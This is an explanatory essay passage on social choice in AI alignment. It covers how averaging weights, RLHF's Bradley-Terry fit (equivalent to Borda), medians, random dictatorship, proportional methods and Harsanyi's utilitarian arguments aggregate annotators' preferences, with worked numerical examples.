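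The case for averaging is also weaker on the dial itself. Splitting an answer 60–40 gives both camps part of what they asked for, but setting 4.8 produces a third kind of assistant rather than a mixture of few warnings and many. Choosing it is fair only if a moderate miss for everyone is better than a good fit for some and a bad one for others.

### Averaging moral weights

A dial covers one behaviour. To cover many decisions at once, a developer can describe each option by a list of features, and each person by a list of weights for how much each feature matters to them. Each list is called a vector. The developer scores an option for a person by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose Ana gives caution a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 2. An answer with caution 3 and brevity 1 scores 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 for Ana, and one with caution 1 and brevity 3 scores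 7, so Ana prefers the shorter answer.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed averaging such lists to decide what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. The data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows people a car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. About 1.3 million people had made more than 18 million choices. The features included whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of twenty types, from pregnant women to dogs.

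The method has four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of options.
2. Find the weights β that best explain those choices, assuming that the person prefers option x to option z with probability Φ(β·(x − z)). Here β·(x − z) is the difference between the two scores, and Φ turns it into a probability using the normal distribution.
3. Average everyone's weights into a single list.
4. In an emergency, score the available options with the average list and choose the highest.

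The averaging happens in advance because a car has no time to run 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues justify it by proving that, for any option, the average list gives a score as close as possible to the mean of people's own utilities. Their measure of closeness depends on the squared gap between the two, which is the same squared loss that leads to the mean on the dial.

They also prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters after this step. Under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the result to other classes of rules and preference models. They think this helps designers, who can justify a decision by the merits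 of all the rules that support it.

The voting rules agree here because averaging has replaced the real population with imaginary voters who share one list of weights and differ only by random noise. Voting rules pick different winners when people disagree, as three rules did with 23 people's rankings, so their agreement here is less reassuring than it sounds. The designer has to justify the averaging, because that step has already settled the conflict between people.

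Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing its choices with those of the Borda rule, applied to rankings sampled from the individual models. The choices matched in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. But the test assumes the individual models are accurate, and each model's 23 weights are estimated from about 14 choices by one person. The test also doesn't show which group the car's choices favour when groups of people want different things.

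The argument for averaging weights is good if they measure utility on the same scale for everyone. An option's score under the average list is then its average utility, so choosing the highest-scoring option maximises total utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a version of this for models that choose partly at random, showing that total welfare approaches its maximum as the model follows the average list more decisively. But weights fitted to people's choices don't measure utility this way. Someone who answers consistently gets larger weights than someone who wavers, and so has more influence on the average without necessarily caring more.

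### How a minority fares

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often a minority gets its way under this method. They treat each list of weights as an arrow. Only its direction affects choices, because doubling all the weights leaves every ranking the same. Their model has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same arrow. All arrows have length 1, so neither group is treated as caring more. The options are random, with every direction equally likely.

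The share of all pairs of options that the two groups disagree about is then the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. If the arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree about half the pairs. The share of the disputed pairs that the minority wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

Suppose the minority makes up 40 per cent of the population and the arrows are at right angles. If the majority's arrow is (1, 0) and the minority's is (0, 1), the average is (0.6, 0.4), which is 33.7° from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore wins 33.7/90, or 37.4 per cent, of the contested cases. The same calculation for other angles and for a smaller minority gives the following results.

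| Angle between the groups | Share of pairs contested | Contested cases won by a 40% minority | Contested cases won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39.0% | 18.2% |
| 90° | 50% | 37.4% | 15.6% |
| 120° | 67% | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| 170° | 94% | 11.0% | 1.9% |

When people state their positions honestly, the minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more, which is when the minority has the most to lose. The opposing parts of the two groups' arrows cancel out, and what remains points the majority's way because the majority has more people. If the groups were exact opposites, the minority would win nothing. With milder disagreement, a large minority wins nearly its full share.

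All this assumes that people report their weights honestly. The majority can always misreport its weights so that the average points the same way as its true arrow. In the right-angle case, it reports (0.745, −0.667), pretending to dislike a feature it doesn't care about. The average is then 0.6 × (0.745, −0.667) + 0.4 × (0, 1), or about (0.447, 0), which points where the majority wants. The minority can't improve on its honest report, so this is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its report. The minority now wins none of the contested cases instead of 37.4 per cent.

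Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every contested case in any pure-strategy equilibrium, one in which each group settles on a single report. Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the population. For a 40 per cent minority, the limit is about 138°. Beyond that limit, the minority can pull the average towards itself from either side, and the majority can't block both moves with one report, so the reports never settle.

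Exaggeration distorted the result much less on the dial, moving it from 4.8 to 4. The three people who wanted few warnings couldn't report anything below 0, so they couldn't cancel out the other two people's reports. With arrows of equal length, the larger group can always cancel the smaller group's sideways pull and still have some pull left over.

Visitors to a website who judge about a dozen dilemmas are unlikely to make these calculations. The equilibrium requires people to know how large the groups are and which way the average points, and to report their weights directly. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members wouldn't need to coordinate, but the result still seems more relevant to organised campaigns than to ordinary respondents.

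Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this model, but the majority then wins every contested case, even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person chosen at random would give a 40 per cent minority its way 40 per cent of the time, on average.

### A median for strategic labelling

The same kind of lie works in RLHF when a developer fits a reward model for each annotator and adds up the models' scores. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two features and two annotators, here called Ana and Ben. Ana cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and Ben only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Answer A has features (½, ½) and answer B has (¾, 0). If both annotators are honest, A wins by 1 to ¾, and Ana gets ½. If Ana labels as though weighting the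 features (1, −1), A's total falls to ½, so B wins and Ana gets ¾.

They prove that in the worst case, one annotator who does this can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. They also prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method, which would prevent this completely, can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare when there are k annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

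To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that annotator's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights behind those comparisons.
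3. Consider every way of picking one list of weights from each region, and take the median of each weight. This gives a set of possible median lists.
4. Judge each way the model could behave by the lowest score that any of these lists gives it, and choose the behaviour whose lowest score is highest.

If the model can set each feature independently, the best behaviour maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. Only the signs of the medians matter, so the method is in effect a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who wants more of a feature can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, for the same reason that the person at 8 can't move the median of the dial.

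The method would be fully strategyproof if annotators could state their weights directly. Instead, it estimates the weights from their comparisons, and an error can give a weight the wrong sign, which leaves a small incentive to lie. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many comparisons would roughly halve this limit. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours.

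The welfare cost has two parts. One, of order √(d/k), comes from using the median instead of the mean. The other, of order k√(d/n), comes from estimation error. Adding annotators shrinks the first part but increases the second. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The first part shrinks only if the population's median weights are close to its mean weights. The proof assumes that the median of a growing sample approaches the population's mean, which holds for symmetric distributions but not for lopsided ones. Suppose three fifths of people give caution a weight of −1 and two fifths give it +4. The population's median is −1 and its mean is +1, however many annotators the developer hires. The method would minimise caution, although maximising it would produce more total welfare. The positions of the five people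 on the dial are lopsided in a similar way.

The assumption that features vary independently is also demanding, because many of the features people care about do not. For example, a model can't make an answer as brief and as thorough as possible at the same time.

Another drawback of the median, when a question has a correct answer, is that it can't give full weight to the most accurate rater. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that takes the median of ratings in each of many rounds. As a result, the average loss per round never falls to zero, even if every rater is honest.

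Wojtowicz and colleagues leave estimation aside and look for rules that are exactly strategyproof once people have reported their weights. One option is to hold a separate vote on each choice the deployed model will face, using each person's weights only to determine which answer they prefer. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because each vote counts the same however much the person cares.

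## The rule that training on pairwise comparisons applies

A developer who averages people's weights, or holds a separate vote on each choice, has to keep track of who prefers what. Standard RLHF instead pools everyone's comparisons and fits one score to each answer. Under idealised conditions, these scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda rule, which gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option and adds up the points.

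That order can differ from the majority's. Suppose five people rank three answers to the question about painkillers. Answer A gives only the dangerous dose, B adds a line of caution, and C adds the same caution in slightly clumsier words.

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda rule picks B, which gets one point from each of the three people in the first row and two from each of the others, for a total of 7. A gets 6 and C gets 2. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same rankings, with colours instead of answers, and describes this outcome as counterintuitive.

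### From the loss to the Borda score

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard fit, uses the function σ to turn the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. The developer chooses the scores r that minimise a loss, the sum of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all recorded comparisons.

1. Raise the score of answer y slightly. For each comparison that y won against some z, the loss falls at the rate 1 − σ(r(y) − r(z)). For each one that y lost, the loss rises at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)).
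2. Added together, these rates equal the number of wins the model predicts for y minus the number y actually had. At the minimum this difference must be zero, so each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins.
3. Count each answer as tying with itself, so that all answers face the same opponents. The predicted wins for an answer with score t are then f(t) = n Σ σ(t − r(z)), summed over all answers z. This total rises with t.
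4. An answer with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score. Its actual wins are its Borda points, so the scores and the points give the same order.

If we fix A's score at 0, the best fit for the five people gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do. It also understates B's support against C, and the two errors cancel, so B's predicted total of 7 wins is correct.

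Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later stated the Borda result for RLHF.

The proof assumes that the developer knows what share of the population prefers each answer in every pair, and that each answer's score can take any value independently of the others. In practice, annotators see only a few pairs, and one neural network computes all the scores. Borda therefore only approximates what training does.

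Even in the ideal case, the result depends on which answers the developer compares. On the warnings dial, if people compare all the settings from 0 to 10 and ties count as half a point, setting 3 wins with 31.5 points to 31 for setting 2. But suppose the model that generates the answers is cautious and produces only settings 3, 8, 9 and 10. Setting 8 then wins by 10 points to 9 for setting 3, although three of the five people prefer 3 to 8. Setting 8 gains points from those three people, at 1, 2 and 3, because they all rank it above 9 and 10.

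This isn't always a defect, because the Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. If C were a long lecture, the two people who rank A below it would seem to dislike A strongly. Nobody ranks B last, so B would be a reasonable compromise. Critics reply that such a rule rewards blandness.

Further training can magnify a narrow lead. With the usual drift penalty, the ideal trained assistant gives each answer with its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. β is larger when the penalty is weaker. B's lead of 0.31 over A multiplies the odds of B against A by about 1.4 when β is 1, and by about 21 when β is 10.

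### Near-copies

B beats A only because the options include C, which is nearly the same answer as B. Without C, A wins by three votes to two. Adding C gives B five more points, because all five people prefer B's wording to C's, but it gives A only three. The small difference in wording between B and C therefore changes whether the assistant cautions people at all.

Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so near-copies are likely to be common in training data. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that adding a near-copy of an answer should barely change any existing score, and that the copy should score close to the original. They prove that the standard method of fitting scores does not meet this requirement, even when people split about evenly between near-copies.

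For example, suppose 20 people compare a plain answer, a short warning and a lecture. Twelve like the plain answer best and eight like it least. Fifteen prefer the short warning to the lecture. The plain answer wins with 24 Borda points to 23 for the short warning. If a reworded lecture is added and people split evenly between the two lectures, the plain answer rises to 36 points, but the short warning rises to 38 and wins. The added lecture gives the short warning 15 points and the plain answer only 12, because 15 people prefer the short warning to either lecture and 12 prefer the plain answer to either.

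To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by how distinctive it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. When a near-copy is added, it and the original roughly split the original's weight. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers. In the example, each lecture would have half the weight of the original lecture, and the plain answer would lead again by 24 to 23.

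Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted fit on descriptions of Paris. They used a language model to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard fit, but the scores stayed about the same under the weighted fit. They built the case to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how often it occurs in practice.

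The repair has two weaknesses. The developer must decide which answers count as close, and a measure that puts "take no more than" near "take more than" would be dangerous. The proof also assumes that people split about evenly between near-copies, but all five people prefer B to C. If A has weight ½ and B and C have ¼ each, B still wins, with a weighted win rate of 57.5 per cent against A's 55, counting each answer as tying with itself.

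### Keeping only the majority's label

The rule changes if the developer first flattens split judgements to the majority's label. The steps above still apply, but an answer now earns one win for each majority that prefers it, instead of one for each person. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A gets the highest score. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. (After flattening, the best-fitting scores can grow without limit, so the developer has to add a penalty on large scores. The penalty doesn't change the order.)

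Flattening the labels therefore replaces one voting rule with another, although it looks like data cleaning. The Copeland rule always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. On the dial it picks setting 3, whichever other settings the developer lists alongside it. But it treats a majority of 51 per cent the same as one of 99 per cent. It can also leave ties. Among the 23 people whose majority preferences formed a cycle, each of the three answers beats one other, so all three tie. Near-copies can still affect the scores in such a cycle, because a copy of C would give B a second win.

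*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF also picks the Condorcet winner if only one person labels each comparison. That assumption is often realistic, because developers may generate a new pair of answers for every annotator. But a reward model generalises between similar pairs, so it may still blend the labels of people who disagree.

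### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone ranks B above C, the Borda rule does too, because B gets more points than C from every person. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee can fail when the reward model has to calculate scores from an answer's features instead of giving each answer its own score.

They study linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. In a version of their construction with simple numbers, 60 per cent of people give two features the weights (1, 1) and the other 40 per cent give them (−1, 0). The data contain three answers with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and a near-copy of each. The larger group values the three main answers at 3, 2 and 0, and the smaller group at −2, −1 and 0, so the groups rank them in opposite orders. The weights that best fit the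 pooled comparisons are about (0.27, 0).

The near-copy of the last answer has features (−0.01, 0.015). The larger group values it at 0.005 and the smaller group at 0.01. Both groups value the original at 0, so everybody prefers the copy. The fitted model gives the second feature no weight, so it scores the copy at about −0.003, below the original.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. When people disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, because it strongly contradicts some of them. Disagreement therefore limits how large the weights can be. Within that limit, training chooses the weights that reduce the loss most, so it favours comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. A tiny difference between two answers has little influence on the weights,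 even if everyone agrees which answer is better.

More flexible models can still fail in this way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial scores of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded weights. Changing the data is more promising. Under some further assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all involve differences of the same size. Real data aren't this uniform, but developers can choose or reweight comparisons to make them more so.

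Flattening the labels doesn't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues show that it makes a linear model follow the majority's ranking whenever one exists and the model can produce it. But they also prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a rule that allows only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that can come first in such a ranking, the rule picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. To apply it, the developer needs to know only which preferences are unanimous and which way each majority leans.

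These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often. Large groups of annotators seldom agree completely, and the difference in the example is too small for anyone to care much about. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in methods that judge answers by a constitution. The trained model could then favour an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

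### Answering as a random labeller would

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a conclusion about the same training that seems to contradict the Borda result. They prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as a much simpler procedure, which draws one of each question's labellers at random and gives the answer that person picks.

They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed list of an answer's features. They also assume that the deployed model chooses between two answers at a time, with the fitted probabilities σ(r(y) − r(z)), and that the questions it faces resemble those in the training data. Under these assumptions, a person's welfare depends only on the average amount of each feature in the answers the model chooses. At the minimum of the loss, the answers the model would choose have the same average features as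 the answers people chose. This is the condition in step 2, applied to features instead of separate answers.

The five-person example shows how both results can be true. The table gives the chance of choosing the first answer in each pair.

| Pair | Fitted model | Random labeller |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 42% | 60% |
| A or C | 78% | 60% |
| B or C | 82% | 100% |

The two procedures differ on every pair, but if the pairs are equally common, both give A 40 per cent of the time, B 47 per cent and C 13 per cent. Those shares are the Borda points (6, 7 and 2) divided by their total, 15. A person who cares only about how often they get each answer does equally well under both.

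The Borda result describes the order of the scores, and the random-labeller result assumes that the model keeps choosing answers with the fitted probabilities. If the developer instead trains the assistant to give the highest-scoring answer every time, it gives only B. The same data can therefore lead to a mixture of answers or a single winner, depending on how strongly the developer trains the assistant towards high scores.

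The difference also affects whether people can gain by lying. Suppose the three people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B. The points become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B. If the assistant always gives the highest-scoring answer, they gain from the lie, because the assistant now gives A instead of B. If it chooses with the fitted probabilities, A's share stays at 40 per cent, but they get C more often and B less often, which is worse for them.

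If labellers always pick the answer they truly prefer, and each person's chance of being the labeller is the same for every question, the random-labeller procedure is equivalent to a random dictatorship. This rule draws one person, with probabilities set in advance, and does what that person wants. It is strategyproof because your report matters only if you are drawn, and then you get exactly what you asked for, so you can't gain by misreporting what you want. The developer doesn't have to hold a draw, because Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match its expected effect as closely as the developer likes.

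On the dial, a random dictatorship uses settings 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10 each a fifth of the time. The person at 10 gets an average utility of 4.8, against 3 under the median setting, but the average total utility is only 30.8, against 35 at the median. The rule is wasteful here because it never compromises. Keeping the dial at the mean setting, 4.8, would leave the people at 1 and 10 exactly as well off on average and make the other three better off.

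The loss can be much larger when a few people care a great deal. Suppose four people would each gain one point if the assistant left out a warning, and a fifth would gain five points if it included one. Always including the warning produces half a point more in total than tossing a coin. The random dictatorship leaves it out 80 per cent of the time, which produces 0.3 points less than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever each person's probability of being drawn, a random dictatorship achieves almost none of the available gain over a coin toss in some populations. The exception is when the developer's measure of total welfare counts only one person. They found smaller losses in four sets of real preferences, where such lopsided conflicts were rare.

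The equivalence also means that whoever assigns labellers to questions decides whose preferences count. If doctors label most of the medical questions, the model's medical answers will mainly reflect what doctors prefer, which may be sensible.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

Random dictatorship gives every group influence in line with its size. Training an assistant to maximise one score doesn't, and neither does Nash learning.

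*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called population-proportional alignment. It groups people by their favourite answer and asks that the assistant give each answer with a probability of at least α times the share of people who favour it, where α is as close to 1 as possible. Random dictatorship achieves α = 1, but it requires knowing everyone's favourite, which pooled comparisons don't reveal. For example, if half of a population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second.

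The comparisons do limit how many people can have each answer as their favourite. If only 40 per cent of people prefer B to A, then B can be the favourite of at most 40 per cent. Kim and colleagues therefore take each answer's lowest share of the vote against any other answer, and make the answer's probability proportional to that share. For the five people, the lowest shares are 60 per cent for A, 40 for B and 0 for C, since nobody prefers C to B. The assistant gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent, which matches the share of people who have each as their favourite.

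The method is less accurate when there are many similar options. If people split evenly between B and C, as they might if the two were nearly identical, C's lowest share rises to 40 per cent. A's probability then drops to 43 per cent, and the two cautious answers share the other 57. On the dial, with all 11 settings listed, settings 4 to 7 together get 44 per cent of the probability, though none is anybody's favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/M, where M is the number of options.

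Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, because a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives nothing to the supporters of other answers. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves their method gradually from proportional shares towards a single winner. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The fully proportional version had an α of 0.49, and people preferred its choice to a randomly picked film 60 per cent of the time. RLHF and Nash learning reached 78 and 77 per cent, but both had an α of 0. In two tests with language models, using preferences supplied by GPT-4.1, the proportional version raised α from 0.38 to 0.50 for styles of answer but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for levels of expertise.

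Another approach is to train several reward models that can rank answers differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a weight and requires that, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score one higher match the share of annotators who prefer it. Giving weight 0.6 to a model that ranks the answers A, B, C and 0.4 to one that ranks them B, C, A matches the five people's preferences exactly. The developer doesn't need to know who gave which label or sort people into groups, but does need several people's labels on the same pair, so flattened data can't be used.

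Matching the shares exactly is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. An approximate match is much easier to represent, because the number of models needed for a mean squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. The method trains one model on the observed shares, trains the next on the remaining errors, and adjusts the weights after each step. On four datasets, two to four models matched annotators' splits better than any single model that always sides with one answer in each pair, and the improvement levelled off at around six. This is a modest test, since a single model that predicted probabilities could also match the split on each pair. The advantage of several models is that each has a consistent point of view, which the developer can use to train a separate version of the assistant.

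The developer still has to decide how to use these versions. It can draw one at random for each answer, according to the weights, which gives each view a share of the answers but means that the view a user gets depends on chance. The developer can instead show several answers side by side, combine them into one, or choose the version that fits a preference the user has stated. A matched set of models may include some with extreme views. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme models without much loss of accuracy, and they suggest a neutral answer or a refusal for some highly contested topics.

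## Maximising the sum of utilities

Proportional influence gives each group its share of the answers, regardless of how much those answers matter to it. The utilitarian rule instead picks the option with the largest total utility, which is also the one with the largest average utility for a fixed set of people.

On the warnings dial, the rule agrees with the majority and picks the median, setting 3, because everyone loses one point of utility per step from their preferred setting. If the person at 10 loses five points per step instead, the rule picks 10, although the median is still 3. In general, if this person loses w points per step and everyone else loses one, the rule picks the median after counting this person w times. The result is 3 if w is below 2, 8 if w is between 2 and 4, and 10 if w is above 4.

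The rule therefore responds to how much people care, but its result also depends on how we scale each person's utility. We would get the same numbers if the person at 10 cared no more than anyone else but rated settings on a scale five times as long.

Only the size of the units matters, because adding 100 points to one person's utility for every setting raises every total by 100. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives an example. If you have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, you might give it to the friend who would enjoy the concert most. You need to compare how much each friend would gain, but not how happy they are overall.

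### Harsanyi's two arguments

Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham never explained why we should add these effects rather than combine them another way. From the 1950s, John Harsanyi offered two arguments for adding them.

Both start from choices under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet certain axioms, we can give each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. One axiom, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, never changes which one the person prefers. Suppose Ana likes a plain answer best and a lecture least, and is indifferent between a short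 warning and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the plain answer and a 30 per cent chance of the lecture. If the plain answer is worth 1 and the lecture 0, the short warning is worth 0.7. We can shift or stretch Ana's whole scale without changing the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

The aggregation theorem, which goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three premises:

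1. Each person's ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for that person, meets the axioms.
2. The overall ranking, from better to worse for the group, also meets them.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking must therefore order lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with positive weights. By premise 3, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the list of expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, and by premise 2, the overall value of the coin toss is also halfway between the overall values of the outcomes. A formula that always takes halfway points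 to halfway points is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, and premise 3 makes the weights positive. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, proved the same theorem in a different version of decision theory, so the result doesn't depend on the details of von Neumann and Morgenstern's version.

Harsanyi's other argument imagines an impartial observer who is about to become one member of the group, with an equal chance of being each. It has four premises:

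1. The observer's preferences meet the axioms, including preferences between lotteries over who they will be.
2. So do the preferences of each member of the group.
3. If the observer knew they would be Ana, they would rank lotteries exactly as Ana does.
4. One option is morally better than another if and only if the observer would prefer it.

The observer then chooses the option with the highest average utility. On the dial, the observer can expect 7 points from setting 3, about 6.6 from the mean setting of 4.8, and 4.8 from setting 10.

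### Objections and replies

The aggregation theorem allows any positive weights. On the dial, suitable weights can make any of the five ideal points the winner, so the theorem supports adding utilities but not weighting them equally. Greaves accepts this criticism. Equal weighting requires a common unit of utility and the further premise that everyone counts alike. The observer has an equal chance of being each person, but still has to judge whether becoming Ana with a plain answer is better than becoming Ben with a warning.

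Another objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that utilities derived from lotteries may not measure welfare. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls similarly objected that these utilities reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Suppose people are cautious about risk, so that the utility we infer from their choices is the square root of their true welfare. One outcome gives two people welfare of 100 and 0, and another gives them 49 each. The first has more total welfare, 100 against 98. But the inferred utilities add up to 10 for the first and 14 for the second, so Harsanyi's sum favours the second.

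Greaves replies on Harsanyi's behalf that the word "welfare" had no precise scale that he could have got wrong. Someone who asks for a cube "twice as big" may mean twice the side, the surface or the volume, and there is no fact about which until they choose. Similarly, Harsanyi chose a scale for welfare and then argued that utilitarianism is true on that scale. This may settle what to call his conclusion, but a developer still has to choose between measures of welfare that can favour different default behaviours. Annotators also compare definite answers, not lotteries, so their labels don't supply the utilities that Harsanyi's theorem adds up.

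Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that maximising the sum of utilities can ignore fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and each would get utility 1 with it and 0 without it. Giving it to either patient produces a total of 1, and so does tossing a coin, so Harsanyi's sum ranks all three policies equally. Many people think the coin toss is fairer and therefore better. If they are right, the overall ranking breaks the independence axiom, under which a random choice between two equally good options is no better than either.

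A utilitarian can answer that once the coin has landed, one patient has the kidney and the other does not, so the toss has helped nobody. If losing by chance is easier to bear than losing by someone's decision, that difference belongs in the patients' utilities, and the total will then favour the toss. Another response is to give up expected utility theory for both the group and its members, which makes it possible to add up how good each person's prospects are and still prefer the toss. Under Harsanyi's sum, a developer never has a reason to let an assistant choose its answers by lottery, because some single answer is always at least as good as any lottery over answers.

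Premise 3 of the theorem is also more questionable than it looks when people disagree about facts. Suppose Ana expects a planned update to reduce warnings, and Ben expects it to increase them. Both favour the update, but at least one of them is wrong about its effect. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that in such cases we should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs.

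Rawls accepted the idea of choosing without knowing who you will be, but denied that the people choosing could assign probabilities to their possible positions. He thought they would use maximin and protect whoever ends up worst off. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) replies that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For example, someone who always guarded against the worst case would refuse a painkiller with a one-in-ten-million risk of a fatal reaction, however bad the headache. But Rawls was concerned with a single choice of a society's basic rules, so everyday examples don't refute him. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) argues that neither side made a mistake in decision theory and that their models express different moral ideals. On this reading, Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses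 an impersonal view in which people's utilities are combined. For a warnings default, the stakes are usually modest and the developer can estimate how many users want each option, so assuming an equal chance of being any user is easier to defend than in Rawls's case.

### Putting people on one scale

Harsanyi thinks we can compare people's gains because the same psychological laws govern everyone. In principle, one function could give any person's utility from their circumstances and characteristics, such as their upbringing and experience. We know this function only roughly, so we will sometimes misjudge people, especially those whose backgrounds differ from ours, but these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless. He accepts that some comparisons may be impossible. For example, an outsider may have no way to tell whether admirers of a very obscure form of abstract art greatly enjoy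 it or are deceiving themselves. Warnings about painkillers seem closer to the ordinary cases, where we can compare people's gains at least roughly.

Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparing utility between people, using an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. The unit of utility is the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice, and each unit counts the same for everybody. This gives the sum a definite meaning, but people who notice finer differences count for more, and nobody knows how to measure these units from ratings of chatbot answers.

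A more practical method is to rescale everyone's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. This stops the person at 10 from gaining influence by using a longer scale. But if this person really cares five times as much, rescaling removes that difference too, and the dial goes back to 3. With only two options, rescaling turns the utilitarian rule into a majority vote, because everyone gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. Setting 1 then beats setting 6 by 3 to 2, although its total was lower before rescaling.

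Rescaling also favours people who prefer settings near the middle of the dial. Suppose three people want setting 10 and two want setting 5. The difference between these settings is half the range from best to worst for someone who wants 10, but the whole range for someone who wants 5. Setting 5 therefore wins by 3.5 to 3, although the majority wants 10 and 10 would have the larger total without rescaling.

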